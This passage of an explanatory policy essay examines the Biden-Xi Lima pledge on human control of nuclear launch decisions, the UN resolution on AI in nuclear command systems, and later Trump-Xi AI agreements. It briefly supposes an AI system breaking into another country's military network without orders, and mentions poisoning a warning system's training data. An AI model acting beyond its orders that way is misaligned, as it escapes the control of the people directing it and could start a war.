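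The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and common ways to check their risks, and that the companies building them should be accountable. He argued, in remarks quoted by Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because "we acted to hold their makers to account." The comparison is a good answer to the claim that oversight must stifle an industry, since aviation is regulated and people still fly. It's a weaker argument for the UN in particular, because national regulators do much of the approving of aircraft and drugs.

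Trump had taken the opposite position days before. At talks with Xi in Shenzhen, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). In September, Trump had brought technology executives together to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

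Countries could write a framework without the United States, as they did with the panel. But many of the companies whose systems Guterres wants to test are American, and testers would have trouble getting access to those systems if the US government rejected the testing regime. Guterres's term ends on December 31, 2026, almost eleven months before his deadline, so his successor will have to deal with this problem.

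## The Lima agreement on human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, less than eight weeks after Biden's UN speech. It was their last meeting before Trump returned to office. Xi criticized American export controls on advanced technology in his opening remarks, according to MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), so this wasn't an easy moment to agree on anything about AI.

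In its readout, the White House (2024) wrote that Biden and Xi had agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." China's readout contains the same commitment in slightly different words.

The sentence on nuclear weapons doesn't mention AI, but the sentences around it make it seem to be about AI. In the one before, the leaders affirm the need to address AI's risks, and in the one after, they stress developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner." Read strictly, the commitment rules out any machine making the decision to use nuclear weapons, including a simple automatic trigger without AI.

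Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that neither country had been about to hand launch decisions to AI. He described the principle as a first step for two nuclear powers facing a long-term risk.

### From American policy to a shared sentence

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy, the Biden administration had already promised to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that the process can't go ahead until a person has acted. Britain and France had made similar commitments, but China and Russia had not. In early May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited them to do so.

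American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on May 14 for their governments' first talks on AI but issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology industry. The White House later called the dialogue "candid and constructive", using a word, "candid", that diplomats often use when the two sides disagreed.

On October 24, Biden signed a memorandum on AI in national security. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) describes the accompanying framework of rules for federal agencies. The framework barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop for actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Agencies could seek waivers from some of the framework's other requirements, but not from this ban. The American Civil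 Liberties Union complained that the policy otherwise let agencies largely decide how to reduce the risks of their systems.

The American rule is broader than the Lima sentence because it covers "informing and executing" a decision. It requires human involvement both when the president is informed beforehand and when other people carry out the decision afterwards. In Lima, Biden got China to agree only to the part of his policy that covers the decision itself.

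Liang wrote that Biden and Xi had "renewed" their commitment to the principle. That was true of Biden, but MPR News reported that China had never made such a statement before. China may never have intended to let a machine launch its weapons, but other governments can't hold it to a policy it hasn't announced. After Lima, an American diplomat could ask a Chinese counterpart how a new system was consistent with Xi's commitment.

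The agreement also has some value as reassurance. If American planners thought China might automate its launch decisions to save time, they would have a reason to consider automating their own. China's position was also becoming more important because its arsenal was growing. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), American diplomats described this growth as the largest nuclear buildup since the end of the Cold War.

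### The one step the sentence covers

Suppose a country launches missiles at the United States. In the US system of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), satellites detect the heat of the engines, and radars pick up the missiles later in flight. Officers assess whether the warning is real, how many missiles there are and where they are going. Staff then present the president with options, which might include waiting, striking military bases or striking more widely. The president decides, and the order goes out to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers, with codes to prove that it is genuine.

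The Lima statement covers only each president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country could still use AI to detect an attack, assess it, draw up the options and transmit the order without breaking the commitment.

Military planners are interested in several of these uses. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank. She found that American, Chinese and Russian sources all discuss using AI for early warning, targeting and supporting commanders' decisions. Some Russian sources also see it as useful for planning retaliation. Some of these uses could make nuclear war less likely, since a system that processes data more accurately might give fewer false alarms.

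The Lima sentence also doesn't settle whether choosing targets is part of "the decision to use" nuclear weapons. If a president orders retaliation and an AI system chooses the targets, a human has decided to use the weapons, but the system may determine whether they hit missile silos or cities.

A leader could switch on a system in peacetime that would retaliate by itself if an attack destroyed the capital. He could argue that he made the decision in advance, but he would have made it without knowing who would attack or whether the system would be right that anyone had. If this counts as human control, then human control is compatible with almost complete automation.

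### A president with ten minutes

A more likely problem is a human who makes the decision but relies on a machine for everything she knows about it. For example, aides might wake a president at night. An AI system reports 40 incoming missiles with 97% confidence, and they'll arrive in ten minutes. Another AI system has ranked her options, and she chooses the top one.

This satisfies the Lima commitment, because a person made the decision. But she had no time to check the warning, and rejecting it would have meant trusting her instincts over a system her advisers considered reliable. Analysts at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warn that an AI model's recommendations can look more objective than a person's, so people under pressure may rely on them too much. AI can also produce output so quickly that it leaves less time for deliberation and diplomacy.

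The analysts also doubt that anyone could know in advance how reliable such a system would be. Developers have little data to train or test it on, so it could do well in simulations but fail in a real crisis. An enemy might also tamper with the training data, perhaps to make the system ignore particular threats, and the tampering might go unnoticed until a crisis.

Even a very accurate warning system can give mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare. Suppose it never misses a real attack and gives a false alarm only once in 10,000 days, or about 27 years, while the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. Over a million ordinary days, there would be about 100 false alarms and one real attack, so roughly 99% of alarms would be false. These numbers are invented, and the same alarm would be much more believable during a war. The president in the example can't tell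 from "97%" on a screen whether the system's designers took the rarity of attacks into account.

Something similar happened in September 1983, when Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

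Petrov was assessing a warning, a step the Lima sentence doesn't cover. Soviet leaders would have decided whether to retaliate. If the Soviet Union had replaced him with software that passed the alarm to those leaders, they would still have controlled the decision in the sense that Biden and Xi affirmed.

Fuller human control would require giving the president a way to check the warning, such as radar data that hadn't passed through the same AI system, and a realistic option to wait. Missile submarines make waiting more realistic because they're likely to survive an attack and can retaliate later. Neither government promised anything like this in Lima.

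### Objections to the agreement

One objection to the agreement is that neither country gave anything up, if Sullivan was right that neither was about to automate launch decisions. But governments find it easiest to accept a rule before they want to break it, and they may want to break this one later. The Observer Research Foundation's analysts think policymakers may become more willing to take risks as the technology advances, and that faster decisions with less human oversight would make miscalculation more likely. With the agreement in place, a government that changed its mind would at least have to explain why.

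Verification is a harder problem because satellites can photograph missile silos but can't show whether a computer advises a commander or replaces him. The difference could be a software setting inside one of a country's most secret systems. Defenders of the agreement can reply that leaders have their own reasons to comply, since few would want to give a machine their greatest power or risk a war because of its mistake. Those reasons make the promise easier to believe, but they also suggest that leaders would have behaved the same way without it.

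The agreement's most important limitation is probably its narrow scope, because AI is much more likely to be used in the steps before a decision to use nuclear weapons than in the decision itself. The usual response to this criticism is Sullivan's, that a shared principle gives the two countries a basis for further talks. A year later, other governments tried to build on that principle at the UN.

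### The UN asks for more

In October 2025, Mexico presented a draft resolution on AI in NC3 to the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The full Assembly adopted it on December 1 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demanded "human control and oversight" of NC3 systems as a whole and urged nuclear states to publish policies explaining how they would ensure it.

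The Assembly cited the Lima commitment, attributing the same words to China and the United States, and urged other countries to make similar declarations. So the commitment did become a starting point, but mostly for countries without nuclear weapons. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, the United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea voted against the resolution, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

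France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, said they voted no because the text didn't "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The three governments also repeated their commitment to human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. Trump's administration thus restated the principle less than a year after taking office, using the broader American wording rather than the Lima wording.

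Their objection doesn't fully explain why they voted against the resolution. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Australia also wanted the text to say more about AI's opportunities, but supported it because it would send a signal about human control. Switzerland had a similar complaint and voted yes, while Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. RSIS suggests that the nuclear states were guarding against new expectations about their conduct, which seems a better explanation. The United States was also rejecting UN governance of AI more generally.

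China explained its abstention to the committee, but RSIS says only that China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear states. It's therefore hard to tell whether China objected to covering all of NC3, to the request for published policies or to discussing them at the UN. The abstention doesn't contradict the Lima agreement, in which Xi affirmed only human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

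Russia made the most substantial criticism. Its delegate said the resolution was premature because countries had no shared definition of AI or of human control, so declarations would be open to many interpretations. He also wanted the nuclear powers to be the main participants in any such discussion. His point about definitions is good, and it also applies to the Lima agreement. But it's a weaker reason to keep the subject out of the Assembly, since governments usually have to discuss a term before they can agree on its meaning.

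The resolution put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's next session, which began in September 2026. The paragraph doing so passed 104 to 8 in a separate vote, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). It is unclear whether the Assembly has voted on a new text since then, and an agenda item doesn't require a vote.

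### Trump and Xi return to the subject

Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026, and by July US and Chinese officials were planning their first AI talks of Trump's presidency, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

Xi visited Washington that September for a three-day summit. On September 26, after it ended, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. They also planned a dialogue on AI for November and agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that China's one-page statement gave few details.

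An incident channel could help with a problem that the Lima sentence doesn't address. If a Chinese AI system broke into an American military network without orders from Beijing, American officers might take this as the beginning of an attack. Chinese officials could use the channel to tell them what had happened, although the Americans would still have to decide whether to believe it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent used the term "SI", for "super intelligence", which Trump's administration prefers to "AI". The White House said in September that Xi had agreed to use the term too, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree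 to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Bessent described the agreement in more than one way. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. These are quite different rules. A single drone strike is a military decision but may not be a major action, and nobody has explained what counts as major.

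In all of these versions, the Shenzhen understanding covers more than the Lima agreement did, because it includes conventional war. This matters for nuclear weapons too, because if an AI system acting on its own attacked another country's early-warning satellites, that country might reasonably fear that a nuclear strike was coming.

But "involved" is weaker than "control". Suppose an AI system selects 200 targets overnight, and an officer approves the whole list with one click in the morning. A human was involved, but may have known almost nothing about any of the targets. The president with ten minutes has the same problem, but this version could come up every day of a war.

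The Reuters story mentions no published text of the Shenzhen understanding. After Lima, the two governments published matching sentences that outsiders could compare. Unless Washington and Beijing publish something similar about Shenzhen, outsiders will have to work out what Trump and Xi agreed from a television interview with the Treasury Secretary.
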